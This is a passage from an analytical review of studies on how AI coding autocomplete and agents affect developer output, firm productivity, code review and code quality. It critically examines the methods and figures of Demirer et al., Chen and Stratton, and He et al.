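Demirer and colleagues study autocomplete and two kinds of agent. Some agents work alongside a developer, who watches and approves their changes. Others take a task, work on it alone and return a pull request. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, so the two kinds overlap.

| Tool | Evidence of adoption | Adoption dates |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot autocomplete | Start of a Copilot subscription | June–December 2022 |
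| GitHub Copilot's agent in the editor | First use in Microsoft's records | May–November 2025 |
| Claude Code | First commit to a `CLAUDE.md` file | February–December 2025 |
| GitHub's agent that works alone | First pull request the agent opened for the developer | May–December 2025 |
| OpenAI Codex | First pull request from a branch named `codex/…` | May–December 2025 |

The 2022 subscriptions are useful because autocomplete was the only AI tool Copilot offered at the time. The evidence for Claude Code is weaker because it is only a settings file. Public data also miss people who use agents only on private projects. According to GitHub's internal records for November 2025, the public traces identified just 24% of the people using autonomous agents, although 73% of that group's agent use was public.

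Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, supplied the confidential subscription and usage records, so outsiders cannot repeat the Copilot estimates. According to the working paper's front page, at least one author disclosed other potentially relevant relationships. Demirer and colleagues name the Chicago AI Incubator and a research institute at Wharton as funders. The results don't obviously favor Microsoft, since Copilot's agent in the editor had a smaller effect than Claude Code at every stage.

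### A comparison group from the year before

Developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so some of the increase in a simple before-and-after comparison would be work they would have done anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools and who was active on the same date one year earlier. Someone who first used Codex on 10 June 2025, for example, would have a partner who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. Among the possible partners, they chose the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

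They used 2024 as the comparison year because developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. However, anything else that changed between the two years could also affect the estimate. Developers in 2024 already had autocomplete and chatbots, so the figures for agents measure the gain over those tools rather than over working without AI.

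Demirer and colleagues divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's average over the 11 weeks before adoption, then subtracted the partner's figure, calculated the same way. If an adopter's commits rise to 2.5 times their earlier level while the partner's rise to 1.2 times, the estimated effect is +130%. The two groups followed similar trends on every measure before adoption. The preferred estimates come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption because people experiment heavily at first. Lines changed rose by about 1,870% in the first week with an agent.

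### From lines to releases

| Tool | Lines changed | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents alongside the developer | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents working alone | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | – |

The last row counts only what agents committed in their own pull requests, as a percentage of the developer's output before adoption. The row above counts what developers committed outside those pull requests, including the work of people who used both kinds of agent. Agents working alone increased pull requests more than commits, presumably because they open pull requests themselves. Their row has no figure for releases because they can't publish releases.

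The abstract gives larger figures, a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, which come from adding up the rows. The same addition puts lines changed at 17.3 times their original level. No developer in the study was observed through that whole change, because the autocomplete figures describe people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures describe people who adopted agents in 2025.

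The effect on releases also varied by tool. Releases rose 29% with Claude Code and 38% with GitHub's autonomous agent, counting only the developers' own work for the latter, but the effect was close to zero for Codex and for Copilot's agent in the editor. These differences may reflect the people who chose each tool rather than the tools themselves, and Demirer and colleagues cannot separate the two. They did find that the gain in commits among Claude Code's earliest adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

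### An average of 26,000 lines a week

Before adopting an agent, the developers in the pooled sample changed an average of 25,906 lines a week, but the median developer in each group changed only about 1,000 to 1,600.

The standard deviation across developers was 658,288 lines, or 25 times the average. For commits, it was less than four times the average. A handful of developers can produce line counts like these. For example, if 999 developers each change 1,300 lines a week and one changes 25 million, the average is about 26,300 lines and the standard deviation is about 790,000.

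Lockfiles and copied libraries are likely causes. Demirer and colleagues use GitHub's total of additions and deletions for each commit, which includes changes to these files. They did remove one source of inflation by counting each commit only once, even if it appeared in several projects. Copying a whole project on GitHub also copies its history, and nearly 19% of distinct commits appeared in more than one project.

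Lines of code are so unevenly distributed that the average is imprecise even with roughly 119,000 adopters. The average of 25,906 lines has a margin of error of about 3,700 lines either way, more than twice what the median developer changed in a week.

Demirer and colleagues winsorised the differences between adopters and their partners so that one huge commit couldn't decide the result. They replaced every value in the top or bottom 1% with the value at the cutoff. If the cutoff were 200 times a developer's usual output, a week at 5,000 times would count as 200 times, which is still an enormous increase.

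### An average of percentages

The 741% is an average of individual percentage changes, which can be very different from the change in total output. Suppose one developer goes from 100 lines a week to 1,580, a rise of 1,480%, and another goes from 20,000 to 20,400, a rise of 2%. The average of the two percentages is 741%, but total output rises by 9%, from 20,100 lines to 21,980.

Something similar seems to have happened in the study. Demirer and colleagues also split developers into tenths by their output before adoption, and estimated the effect of working alongside an agent for each group. Five of the ten groups are shown here.

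| Output before adoption | Lines changed | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | +13,109% | +1,285% | +59% |
| Second-lowest tenth | +1,985% | +381% | +54% |
| Fifth-lowest tenth | +220% | +91% | +35% |
| Second-highest tenth | +14% | +25% | +10% |
| Highest tenth | −3% | +12% | −1% |

Each column ranks developers by its own measure, so a row doesn't describe the same people across columns. Someone who used to change 10 lines a week needs only about 1,300 more to show a 13,000% increase. The highest tenth probably accounted for most of the lines in the sample, and their line count fell slightly, so total lines may have grown far less than 741%.

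Averaging percentages is a reasonable way to study how a tool affects a typical user, since a few prolific accounts would otherwise dominate the result. But the resulting factor of 8.4 is not a valid estimate of growth in the world's total code. Demirer and colleagues also describe the pattern of gains shrinking from stage to stage as robust across the range of activity, but the table shows that lines grew less than commits in the two most active tenths of users.

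### Two tools without AI

Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two tools without AI to test whether it was only picking up busy periods. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features for collaboration. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run on another computer. They dated Docker adoption from a developer's first commit to a `Dockerfile`, much as they did for Claude Code.

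| Tool | Lines changed | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Pro | +179% | +26% | +14% | −23% | +4% | +8% |
| Docker | +183% | +68% | +23% | +22% | +4% | +12% |

The test mostly supports the finding that agents raise the number of commits. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat its effect as the most that busy periods could explain. Subtracting that entire effect still leaves an 86% gain in commits from agents.

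They write that the effects at every stage are "much smaller than those of AI coding tools". That is true in the earlier stages when the comparison is with agents, but not when it is with autocomplete. GitHub Pro, a subscription with no AI, went with a 179% rise in lines, not far below autocomplete's 228%. The 95% confidence interval for GitHub Pro runs from about 20% to 340%, so the difference could easily be chance. Docker's effects on files, pull requests and releases were all larger than autocomplete's.

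The releases figure for agents is also less certain than it looks, because it exceeds Docker's by only 8 percentage points, a gap that could arise by chance. But Docker is an imperfect comparison for 2025, because some of the people who committed their first `Dockerfile` that year may have had an agent write it. Part of Docker's effect would then be an effect of AI.

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of busy periods. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three, in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave autocomplete to a random subset of developers. Across 4,867 developers, access raised completed tasks by 26%. Demirer and colleagues think this supports the 36% rise in commits they found. But the experiments' confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, so it fits the 11% rise they found in pull requests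 equally well.

The evidence on agents is conflicting. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after they adopted agents and found that their coding effort stayed stable. The largest change was in their pull request descriptions, which became 77% longer. The comparison group was 228 developers from projects with no agent activity, but some of them may have used AI privately, which could hide an effect. Going back a year was meant to avoid this problem.

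### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues use a model to explain why a large gain in code would lead to a small gain in releases. In the model, software passes through six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what belongs in a release. AI can supply some of that effort, but its work counts only to the extent that somebody reviews it.

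Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by G, while the effort available at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

G_next = [w × G^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w measures how much a stage depends on the output it receives rather than on the effort people add. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above one, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewing. If σ is below one, both are necessary, and extra code piles up unless someone has time to review it.

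Demirer and colleagues chose the two values that best fit the results for autocomplete, because it helps only with writing lines and leaves the later stages to people. They found w = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. That makes ρ equal to −3, and the formula becomes

G_next = [0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines by 228%, so G starts at 3.28. The formula then gives (0.25 + 0.75/3.28³)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.54, which is a 54% gain in files under the model. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives the figure for commits, and so on.

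| Stage | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 3.28 (starting value) | 3.28 |
| Files | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Commits | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Pull requests | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Projects | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Releases | 1.09 | 1.10 |

The fit is good, but the model has two adjustable values and only five figures to match, so this is not a demanding test. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and its results suggestive. They use the same weight and elasticity at every stage, although reviewing a pull request and planning a release are very different jobs. They also assume that developers don't move time from coding to reviewing, which would be an obvious response when code takes less time to write.

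If the model is right, writing code faster would bring almost no further benefit. Even unlimited code could increase files by at most 59% and releases by about 9%, which is close to what autocomplete already achieved. Improving a later stage would increase releases more. A tool that raised pull requests by 30% would raise releases by 13%, because only two stages remain after pull requests.

With agents, the first of these limits no longer held, since the number of files rose by 187%. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help directly with the later stages, for example by editing many files at once or summarising a change for reviewers. Demirer told Eastwood, in an interview for MIT's business school (*AI boosts worker productivity*), that some of the remaining bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI does badly. Reviewing is a likely bottleneck too, since *Artificial Intelligence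 in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that review times rose after firms adopted agents.

### Could longer code explain the drop?

A simpler explanation for the steep fall after the first stage is that AI uses more lines for the same work. If so, the line count overstates the initial gain, and less of the gain is lost in later stages than the figures suggest.

Demirer and colleagues accept that verbosity may affect lines and files but give two reasons why it can't explain their results. Verbosity does not change the number of commits, pull requests or releases. And with autocomplete, the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion, yet the gains still shrink at later stages. They also consider whether AI leads developers to split their work into smaller commits. That would inflate the later stages and make the drop look smaller than it is, and the average number of lines per commit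 did not fall.

The point about commits and later stages is strong because it holds even without counting lines or files. The gain from working alongside an agent falls from 109% in commits to 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases.

The argument about autocomplete is weaker. A developer can accept a 12-line suggestion because it works and takes one keystroke, even though she would have written only 5 lines herself. The 179% rise among GitHub Pro subscribers also suggests that much of the increase in lines attributed to autocomplete may be unrelated to AI.

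Kwa estimated that developers in METR's controlled trial added 1.83 times as many lines with AI. Verbosity on that scale would explain only part of the gap between lines and commits. Dividing the agents' 8.41-fold gain in lines by 1.83 leaves 4.6, still more than double the 2.09-fold gain in commits.

Larger commits may also contain more work. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that commits made with agents' help were larger than those by people alone, and that a large proportion of them added features or fixed bugs. Mao and colleagues found that AI-assisted commits were smaller, but they studied code that developers had labelled as AI-written, much of it from chatbots.

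Verbosity affects the model much more than the basic finding. The elasticity of 0.25 depends heavily on the steep drop from lines to files, which is where padding would distort the figures most. If autocomplete had made code 1.83 times as long for the same work, the true gain in lines would be 1.79 instead of 3.28. A model with an elasticity of one and a weight of 0.68 would then predict gains of 1.49, 1.31, 1.20, 1.13 and 1.09 at the later stages, which fit the measurements about as well as the published model does.

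The two versions give different long-run predictions. If the elasticity is one, releases have no ceiling and a tenfold true gain in code would eventually raise them by about 40%, but if it is 0.25, the rise could never exceed 9%. This is only an illustration, because Kwa's factor comes from a later kind of tool, but it shows that we can't tell from the line counts how tight the bottleneck is.

### A smaller sample for releases

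The figures for lines and releases also describe different groups of people. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave out anyone with no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption. About 119,000 agent adopters contributed to the estimate for lines, but only about 14,000 to the estimate for releases.

This leaves out people who published for the first time with an agent's help, a group for whom AI may matter a great deal. Many of the remaining developers presumably work on established projects with regular release schedules. If a team publishes a new version on the first of every month, AI could triple the number of new features in each version without changing the number of releases.

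The release measure also has an upward bias. For each week, Demirer and colleagues count how many of the projects a developer committed to in the previous 12 weeks published a release. A release counts even if the developer didn't publish it and wrote little of what is in it. A developer who uses an agent to make small fixes in more projects will therefore be credited with more releases. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 26%, slightly more than releases did.

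Releases are a better sign of finished work than lines of code, but a 20% rise in releases could mean a larger or smaller rise in useful software. The study also excludes software that companies build for their own use, and most web services don't need to publish releases on GitHub.

### More apps, but no more use

App store data can be used to check these results because they show both how many programs people publish and whether anyone uses them. Demirer and colleagues collected data on four stores. For the Apple and Google stores, including the one for Chrome extensions, they used repeated snapshots, which let them count apps that have since disappeared.

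| Store | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |

The fourth, SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration. The acceleration in Apple's App Store best fits the timing of coding agents. The growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common, and Google Play's numbers had been falling for years before they recovered.

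The number of new apps grew, but their total use did not. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings (for Apple) or downloads (for Google and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

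Demirer and colleagues go further than the data allow when they conclude that the extra apps have brought users little and rule out the possibility that people are finding apps that suit them better. The share of Apple apps that reach ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps still rises if launches grow by more than half. Launches have since about doubled, so if the share has held at 14%, roughly a third more apps are getting at least a small audience. An app built for a sports club or a family business may also be useful even if it never gets ten ratings.

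More recent figures for Apple's App Store also show new apps growing much faster than downloads. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) reports estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower of about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026. New apps doubled in that half-year while downloads rose only 2%, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026). The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before, but Demirer and colleagues could not tell which.

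The data on these developers end in March 2026, and agents have become much more common since. Agents opened over 40% of all pull requests on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March, according to the company's annual survey of its platform (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

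## 718 firms: more code, longer reviews and no clear rise in finished work

Releases on GitHub leave out much of the software that companies build for their own use or run as web services. Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied that kind of work using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote about 30% more lines of code, but the firms did not clearly finish more work.

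### How the study works

The August 2026 version of the working paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million recorded events between January 2021 and March 2026. For each firm, Jellyfish combines the code history with staff records, calendars, data on AI use and records from Jira, a program where teams list their tasks. Each task is called an issue, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. An epic is a group of issues that make up a whole project or feature.

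Chen and Stratton measure code by lines added, commits and pull requests, and finished work by the number of issues and epics a firm resolves. A team resolves an issue once the code for it is running in production, so a draft still waiting for review doesn't count.

The firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton can compare firms that already had agents with firms that did not. Suppose Firm A starts using agents in March and Firm B in October. By summer, Firm A's engineers have gone from 5,000 lines a month each to 6,700, while Firm B's have gone from 5,000 to 5,200. If Firm A would otherwise have grown like Firm B, agents added 1,500 lines a month per engineer, or 30%.

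The two firms are invented, but the increase is realistic. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written Pipeline Mag article about the paper, puts the actual increase at roughly 1,500 lines per worker per month.

The method depends on that assumption. Chen and Stratton defend it by pointing out that security checks, legal approval and trials take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons probably unrelated, or nearly so, to how fast the firm is growing. But a firm might rush approval because a big project is about to start, and the extra code for that project would then look like an effect of AI.

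### What changed after adoption

A newer version of the paper, dated 14 November, covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. The November figures below come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), and the August figures on reviews from Pipeline Mag.

| | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +12% (not significant) | +30% | +44% |
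| Commits | +9% | +20% | – |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% | +36% |
| Review time | – | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | – | +35% | +39% |
| Pull requests sent back for changes | – | from 13% to about 25% | – |
| Resolved issues | no clear change | no clear change | +14% (borderline) |

For agents, the August estimates show no clear change in finished work. They rule out a rise of more than 12%, but a rise of 8%, which would be valuable to most companies, would fit the data. The November estimate is 14%, above that upper limit. It covers five more months, newer agents and a different set of firms, and any of these could explain the difference. The 12% limit is therefore best treated as out of date. Finished work still grew much less than code.

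Assistants, meaning autocomplete and chat tools, had small effects. This can be consistent with the randomised experiments of Cui and colleagues, in which autocomplete raised completed tasks by 26%. Those experiments gave the tool to individual developers, whereas Chen and Stratton measure the effect across everyone at a firm that buys it. If one engineer in five used the tool and gained 26%, the firm's average would rise by about 5%.

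Output per engineer can rise even when total output is flat. If a firm finished the same work with 10% fewer engineers, each would be finishing 11% more on average. But Chen and Stratton found no clear sign of staff cuts. Their August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, though the estimate for engineers is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

Longer pull requests do not seem to be the main reason that code grew more than finished work. Lines rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%, and Chen and Stratton found no significant change in its size. In a commentary on the paper's first version, Jellyfish cites its own earlier finding that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18% more code. Both results can be true if AI helped with about a third of the pull requests. Pull requests rose nearly as fast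 as lines, so counting them instead would have misled a manager at these firms almost as much.

### Review as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton think the extra code gets held up in review. In their model, AI changes the number and quality of the drafts engineers produce, and either change can leave reviewers with more work than they can handle.

Suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month, and reviewers sent 13 back for changes. With agents, it opens 123, and reviewers send back about 31. The number that pass without a request for changes rises only 6%, from 87 to about 92.

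Lower quality also reduces how much the same reviewers can approve. Suppose a team has time for 1,000 rounds of review a month. If 13% of rounds end in a request for changes, the team approves 870 pull requests. If 25% do, it approves 750. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of workers who review code rose by 14% after adoption. If that gave the team 14% more review time, it would approve 855 at the 25% rate, still slightly fewer than 870, even if agents wrote more drafts.

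Reviewers received 23% more pull requests, so the volume of drafts is probably part of the problem, along with their quality. Pipeline Mag concludes that only quality is to blame, because pull requests did not get bigger. The cause matters to firms because more reviewers would help with extra volume, whereas Chen and Stratton write that a fall in quality "would require improvements in the technology itself".

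Adding reviewers is also difficult. In the November data, people who already knew the code carried out 83% of reviews, and a firm can't quickly hire someone who knows its code. Firms have instead moved existing staff from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 23% and review labour rose by 43%. Lines of code rose by 44%, so lines per unit of coding labour rose by about 86%, six times the percentage rise in resolved issues.

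They also use the model to project the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises 341%. These projections depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but even in the first, output grows considerably despite the bottleneck in review.

### Where the extra pull requests went

Slower reviews do not by themselves reduce the amount of work a firm finishes. If every review takes a day longer, each change arrives a day later, but after the initial delay just as many arrive each month. If pull requests rise while finished work stays flat, something besides the delay must be happening to the extra pull requests.

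Some of the extra pull requests are waiting for review. If a firm opened 100 pull requests in a 30-day month and each took three days to approve, 10 would be waiting on an average day. With the November figures of 136 pull requests a month and 4.7 days each, 21 would be waiting. That is only 11 more in the queue, while 36 more arrive every month. The queue can't be holding most of the extra work unless reviews take far longer than three days or the queue keeps growing.

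The rest may be changes that developers gave up on, small pieces of issues that they would once have resolved in a single pull request, or improvements that nobody listed in Jira. Jellyfish suggests several such unlisted improvements, including extra testing and tidying up old code. Those would be real gains that the count of resolved issues leaves out.

The delay could also be longer because firms may need months to learn how to use agents well, and large projects take time to finish. Jellyfish gave this delay as one explanation for the first version's results. The higher November estimate fits that explanation, but it would also fit an improvement in the agents themselves. Comparing firms that had used the same agents for 3, 6 and 12 months would help to separate the two explanations.

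Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports rising numbers of pull requests and falling cycle times across more than 700 companies between November 2025 and January 2026. Cycle times can fall even when reviews take longer, because cycle time usually includes writing the code as well as reviewing it. If the time to write a change falls from 5 days to 2.5 and the time to review it rises from 2 days to 3, the cycle shortens from 7 days to 5.5 even though review takes 50% longer.

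### Stricter reviewers or worse code?

The rise in requests for changes might come from stricter reviewing instead of worse drafts. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed was a junior engineer whose company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code after AI-written commits caused outages. Only one person on the junior engineer's project could approve the code, and that person looked at it about once a week. A rule like this would lengthen reviews even if the agents' code were as good as code written by people.

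One interview can't show how many firms have such rules. According to Woodruff, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. This could be either because the drafts were worse and reviewers caught the extra faults, or because the drafts were no worse and reviewers were asking for more. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving reviewers a mixture of AI-written and human code without saying which was which.

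AI tools now write some review comments, so a rise in comments is weaker evidence that people are doing more reviewing. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, and that the tools wrote 23% of review comments. If a firm's pull requests used to attract 100 comments, all from people, and now attract 135, with 23% from tools, people write about 104, hardly more than before. The share of pull requests sent back for changes rose by 12 percentage points. The tools can't explain that whole rise, because they appeared on only 11% of pull requests, and even sending back every one of those wouldn't be enough.

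### Are resolved issues a better measure than lines?

A lockfile or a copied library can add thousands of lines to a commit without resolving an issue, and wordy code can also raise the line count without resolving more issues. A team also has to get the work into production before it counts as finished.

But issues vary in size. Correcting a spelling mistake and rebuilding a payment system can each be one issue. If engineers with agents take on larger issues, the count will understate their progress. Chen and Stratton tested for this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and found no change in the average prediction. This is useful evidence that issues haven't grown, although the model can only detect growth that shows up in an issue's records. If an engineer adds unrequested tests without mentioning them in the issue, the prediction will probably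 stay the same.

Teams may also divide their work differently when they use agents. Atlassian, which makes Jira, reports that five of its engineers working with agents created nearly five times as many issues per person as a team that had built a comparable product the traditional way. It also reports that their output per engineer was about five times as high on several measures, including net lines of code, so the issues may have been about the same size as the other team's. But if other teams start splitting the same work into smaller issues to suit their agents, the number of resolved issues will rise even if output doesn't. The small rise in Chen and Stratton's data would then overstate the increase in output.

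Many issues also involve little or no coding. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton sorted about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms into twelve categories, including project management and administration. They classed 54% of a typical worker's monthly tasks as exposed to AI, meaning they relied on coding and needed little company-specific knowledge. If agents raised the number of those tasks completed by 23%, in line with pull requests, and left the others unchanged, the total would rise by only 12%, the most that the August estimates allow. If the 718-firm study's count of resolved issues includes a similar mixture, part of the gap between code and finished work comes from tasks that agents would not be expected to speed up.

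The number of resolved issues also doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing. A firm could resolve 14% more issues by building features that no customer uses, much as the extra apps in the app stores attracted few users.

### Why one study finds 30% and another 741%

Demirer and colleagues estimated that GitHub developers who started working alongside an agent changed 741% more lines. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) presented this simply as a 741% increase in code written. The gap between 741% and Chen and Stratton's 30% needs explaining, because both figures are for the same general kind of tool.

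Chen and Stratton attribute their lower estimates to counting everyone at a firm that has adopted agents, including people who hardly use them. Demirer and colleagues follow individuals who have started using an agent. We can check how much of the difference this explains by calculating what share of a firm's engineers would need to match the GitHub developers' gains to produce the firm's average, assuming that everyone starts at the same level and the others gain nothing.

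| Measure | GitHub adopters | All workers at adopting firms | Share of users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | +741% | +30% | 4% |
| Commits | +109% | +20% | 18% |
| Pull requests | +65% | +23% | 35% |

If partial adoption were the only explanation, the shares for commits, pull requests and lines would be about the same. Including the work of GitHub agents that work alone brings commits and pull requests close together, at 14% and 17%, but lowers the share for lines to 2%. Partial adoption could therefore plausibly explain the gap in commits and pull requests, but the gap in lines needs a further explanation.

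The most likely explanation is that the two studies calculate averages differently. Chen and Stratton compare the average number of lines before and after adoption, whereas Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change. If an engineer goes from 100 lines a month to 1,600, Demirer and colleagues would count a 1,500% increase. Under Chen and Stratton's method, at a firm where engineers average 5,000 lines a month, her extra 1,500 lines would count as only 30% of one average engineer's output.

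The published results support this explanation, because the GitHub developers who already changed the most lines barely increased their output. Total lines on GitHub might therefore have grown no more than Chen and Stratton's 30%. Those developers' results could somewhat understate the growth, though, because people who were unusually busy before adoption would tend to slow down afterwards anyway. Demirer and colleagues could settle this by publishing the change in total lines.

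Another difference is that Chen and Stratton count lines added, while Demirer and colleagues count lines added and deleted. This matters only if agents change the ratio of added to deleted lines, and neither study's published estimates show whether they do.

The effect of code being private or public is harder to check. Engineers at a firm mostly work on existing products, and colleagues have to approve their code. On GitHub, a developer can start a new project, have an agent write 10,000 lines and commit them without anyone's approval. A study of pull requests would miss most of this code, which may be why *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* found only small differences in length between agents' pull requests and people's. Neither study follows the same developers on both private and public projects, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the kind of project.

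Jellyfish records the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so Chen and Stratton could at least settle the question of partial adoption by comparing engineers who use agents heavily with colleagues at the same firm who don't. They would still have to allow for the possibility that the heaviest users were already the busiest engineers.

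## Cursor in open-source projects: lines added and their later cost

Studies of developers and firms usually count code when someone commits or merges it, so they miss what happens to it later. Developers rewrite some lines within days, and the lines they keep, sometimes for years, can slow later work. He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for this later effect in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the AI code editor used in METR's first trial. The projects added far more lines at first, but the gain soon faded, while their code seems to have stayed more complex.

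### How the study identified Cursor projects

Like Demirer and colleagues with Claude Code, He and colleagues dated each project's adoption of Cursor from its settings files. They searched GitHub for projects with a `.cursorrules` file or `.cursor` folder and counted the first commit that touched either one as the start of adoption. They kept projects with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks) to filter out coursework and toy programs. Most of the 806 projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The median project had only three contributors.

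The comparison group was 1,380 similar projects that never visibly adopted Cursor. For each month, He and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely a project was to adopt Cursor, based on its age and recent activity. They matched each adopter with three projects that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language, then compared how the two groups changed, much as Chen and Stratton did with firms.

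The settings don't show how heavily a team used Cursor. Developers on some of the comparison projects were probably using Copilot or ChatGPT, so the results show what Cursor added to the tools developers already had.

He et al. averaged the logarithms of their measures, so extreme cases affect their figures for lines less than they affect the 741% from Demirer et al. If one project's output rises tenfold and another's falls to a tenth, the average of the two percentage changes is +405%, but the average change on a logarithmic scale is zero.

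### A brief rise in lines

Judging by the comparison, adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month as they would have without Cursor. The gain had disappeared after two months, and it averaged 29% over the whole period after adoption. Any rise in commits was just as brief and averaged 3%, which could easily be chance.

SonarQube's warnings about possible faults rose by 30%, and its score for cognitive complexity, which estimates how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both stayed higher throughout the six months of monthly estimates.

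A short burst of coding can have lasting effects because warnings and complexity are measured across the whole project, while lines added are counted by month. Suppose a project normally adds 500 lines a month, adds 2,000 in its first month with Cursor, and then returns to 500. The project remains 1,500 lines larger than it would otherwise have been, with whatever faults those lines contain. In a second model, project size explained most of the variation in warnings and complexity, but complexity was still 9% higher in projects that used Cursor than in projects that had grown similarly without it.

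The code quality results are less certain than the increase in lines added. Hao He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods. Both showed an increase in lines added, but one showed no significant change in warnings or complexity, with estimates slightly below zero. That method analyses each month's adopters separately, so small groups may have hidden a real effect.

### Does complexity slow later work?

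He et al. also estimated how a project's complexity and warnings in one month affected the number of lines added in the next. They write that doubling complexity reduces that number by 64.5%, and that doubling warnings reduces it by 50.3%. Both percentages appear to be miscalculated, since the model's coefficients give about 39% and 33%.

At the corrected rate, the 42% rise in complexity would reduce later additions by about 22%. That reduction would be substantial, but too small to explain why a three- to fivefold gain disappeared within two months. Developers may also have become frustrated with Cursor and used it less, as He and colleagues suggest, but the study's data cannot show whether they did.

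The estimate also uses lines added to measure how much complexity slows development. A team that spent a month simplifying its code would add few lines, so the model would count that month as a slowdown.

### Later agents

Cursor's agent became its default mode only in February 2025, so most of these projects adopted Cursor at an early stage of agentic coding. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used similar methods to study agents that open pull requests themselves. Most of the projects in that study adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025.

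| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents as a project's first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

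In projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, the gain in lines lasted at least six months. In projects where developers already had an AI editor, agents brought no lasting gain in lines, but complexity rose about as much as in the first group. The second group had only 117 projects, and its complexity was already rising faster than expected two months before adoption, so agents may not have caused all of the increase.

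Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, split the same projects by whether they had committed files of instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. Commits rose by roughly a third in both groups. Writing down the rules may have helped, or teams that write down rules may be more careful in general.

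All of these projects adopted their tools in 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the much stronger agents of late 2026.

### Four counts of one piece of work

Four counts help to separate new code from code that lasts:

- **Gross lines added** are all the lines that developers add, even if they soon delete them.
- **Net growth** is lines added minus lines deleted.
- **Churn** is the number of lines that developers rewrite or remove soon after adding them, often within two weeks.
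- **Surviving lines** are those from a particular change that are still there, unmodified, at a later date.

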